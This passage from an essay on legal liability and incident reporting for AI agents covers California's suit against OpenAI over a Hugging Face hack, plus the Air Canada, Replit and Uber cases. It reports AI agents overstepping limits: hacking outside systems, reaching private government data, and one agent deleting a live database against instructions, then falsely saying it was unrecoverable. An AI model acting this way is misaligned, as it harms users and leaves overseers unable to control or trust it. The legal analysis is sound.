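Bonta wants a court to stop OpenAI's alleged unfair practices, restore money that people and organisations lost because of them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. IBTimes UK reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 for each defendant. It could be far larger if the court counted one violation for every person misled, as California courts have sometimes done. Even then, a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty.

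A company that assigns legal responsibility in its own documents doesn't control whom others will sue. California sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, but neither of the two companies to which OpenAI's governance framework assigns legal responsibility. The state left room to add up to 100 more defendants.

OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address its models' behaviour (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It told the Associated Press that it had also published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked outside systems too, so OpenAI's objection to being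 singled out is fair as a complaint about which company the state chose to sue.

Following industry practice may not be enough as a legal defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for lacking working radios, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

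### Three smaller incidents

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement discounts after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed or used an AI system similarly can't escape liability by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously.

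The ruling also reveals a gap in Reid's acceptance record. The payment system limits what the refund agent can pay, but not what it can promise. If the agent tells a customer she will get $400 back and she buys a replacement because of it, a court might make the retailer honour the promise. Reid's $20,000 limit doesn't include such losses. The retailer could reduce them by having ordinary software write every message that states an amount.

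In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it not to make changes, then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, said that the deletion should never have been possible and promised to separate test databases from live ones. No court had to decide who was liable. Lemkin gave the instructions, but only Replit could change the product to stop an agent from acting against them. A risk acceptance signed by Lemkin beforehand would therefore have named the person with less control over the cause.

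Speed matters more when an agent reaches someone else's data, because restoring a backup, as Lemkin did, can't undo access to private records. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only after a delay. California's complaint against OpenAI also cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK. The responsible company can help most by telling the system's owner quickly, so that the owner can close the gap and warn anyone at risk. The retailer should decide before Reid's trial who would contact an affected customer and how soon.

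### How a written record can become evidence of guilt

A company that records its doubts can learn from them and show that it took care, but the same record can also prove that it knew about a danger. OpenAI's published report on the Hugging Face attack includes the May sighting and the June alert. NPR notes that the state's lawsuit draws on the company's own disclosures.

The best-known example of this danger is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, decided by a California appeals court in 1981. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a motorway, and its fuel tank caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable, and the company could have protected it for a few dollars a car.

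The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award. The evidence included an internal Ford report recommending that the company delay fuel-system protection in its cars from 1974 until 1976 to save $20.9 million. The appeals court concluded that Ford's managers had known of the danger and weighed people's lives against profits.

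Many people remember a different document, in which Ford valued a human life at about $200,000. The law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford had written it for a federal regulator, about fuel leaks when cars roll over, and that the judge kept it from the jury. Regulators often expect companies to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents, and British safety law requires them to do so before refusing a safeguard. *Grimshaw* is therefore not a reason to avoid writing down costs. Ford's documents were so damaging because people could die, the remedy was cheap and those at risk had no say.

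Keeping no record offers a manager little protection, because colleagues can testify about what they told the manager, and a court can ask what a careful company would have known. Destroying documents once a lawsuit is likely can bring separate penalties. Some companies send every awkward question through their lawyers, since American law protects confidential requests for legal advice. But that protection covers the communication and not the underlying facts, such as a failed test. And if only the lawyers can read about the failure, the engineers can't fix it.

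It is better to write down what the company did about each danger. Tom Okafor objected to Reid's trial because the team had run too few tests on missing parcels, and she replied that the retailer could lose at most $20,000. Because the retailer would bear that loss, the exchange shows a careful decision. If Okafor had warned that the agent might disclose addresses, the same reply would look very bad in court, because a limit on the retailer's losses does not protect the customers who would be harmed. Reid would have to act on that warning before release, and merely recording her disagreement would make things worse.

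### Blaming the nearest person

Investigators can also blame someone who had little power to prevent the harm. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

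Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. But it also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to counter their tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one a few months before the crash. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

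The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Vasquez neglected her job and bears some of the blame. But the investigation should not stop with her, because replacing her with a more attentive operator would leave Uber's software and staffing unchanged.

The clerk who checks the refund agent's payments could end up in the same position. In Reid's trial the agent makes at most ten payments a day. At two minutes each, checking them takes the clerk no more than 20 minutes, so it is reasonable to expect careful work. If the retailer later sent all 20,000 monthly cases to one full-time clerk working 160 hours a month, the clerk would have less than 30 seconds for each. If a wrong refund then got through, the manager who set that workload should be held accountable.

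### Reporting without fear of punishment

People who expect to be blamed for an incident have a good reason to keep quiet about it. Aviation partly solves this by keeping learning separate from punishment. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a scheme run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The FAA can waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

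American law also stops people from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use the facts that its investigators collect. This looks like a sensible compromise for AI incidents too, because victims can still prove what happened and investigators can say freely what they think went wrong. Unlike METR and Redwood, the NTSB doesn't let the company under investigation choose which week its investigators examine.

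The retailer can copy some of this without a change in the law. It could promise not to discipline a clerk who reports an honest mistake within a day, and keep the discussion of lessons separate from any disciplinary case. It should not promise immunity to someone who hid a disclosure or switched off a safeguard on purpose. Managers shouldn't earn bonuses for having few reported incidents, since the easiest way to reduce the number is to stop reporting.

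Employees need a way to report concerns outside the company when their own managers are the problem. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous internal channel. In another untested allegation, the state now accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

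Confidential reports and blame-free investigations are not enough, because a customer whose address has reached a stranger also deserves compensation. A company could even avoid paying it by saying that its aim is to learn from the incident. The investigation and the compensation process can run side by side if the company preserves the facts for both.

### Legal duties to report incidents

Lawmakers have started to require incident reports, mostly from the developers of the largest models:

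| Law | Who must report | What they must report, and how fast | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of these models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers; deployers must also tell the provider and the authorities | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and sooner for deaths | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
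| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Reporting duties depend on how the law defines an incident as well as on its deadlines. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53. Many of the 80 losses of control may also fall outside the definition. This would help explain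 why the state relied on subpoenas and older laws.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 would require similar companies to have one. An audit could help with a weakness in the Hugging Face investigation if the auditor checked whether the developer followed its own rules in the months before an incident, and not only during the worst week.

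Deployers have fewer duties, and most depend on what they use the AI for. The EU's high-risk rules cover areas such as hiring, credit scoring and essential public services. An employer that used an agent to choose job applicants would have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it posed a serious risk. An agent that handles refunds would probably fall outside these rules.

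Privacy law would still apply to the disclosed address. If the customer lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation generally requires the retailer to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the disclosure, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the customer is high, the retailer must also tell her without undue delay. The risk is clearly high when a violent former partner now knows where she lives, so the retailer can't wait for its investigation to finish before it warns her.

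None of these laws lets a company excuse harm to other people by producing a signed risk acceptance. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable as a condition for selling them, but this doesn't protect providers against claims from people the systems injure. SB 53 comes closest, with an exception for false statements about risk that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The exception can spare the developer a penalty for the statement, but it doesn't take away a victim's claim.

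The EU's revised product liability rules explicitly apply to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person under these rules. They cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not a purely financial loss such as a missing refund.

An acceptance record can still help the retailer in court if it shows that Reid had good evidence, set sensible limits and stopped the agent promptly. The retailer's contract with the vendor can also require the vendor to reimburse some of the losses. But the customer whose address the agent disclosed signed neither document, so neither prevents her from bringing her claim.
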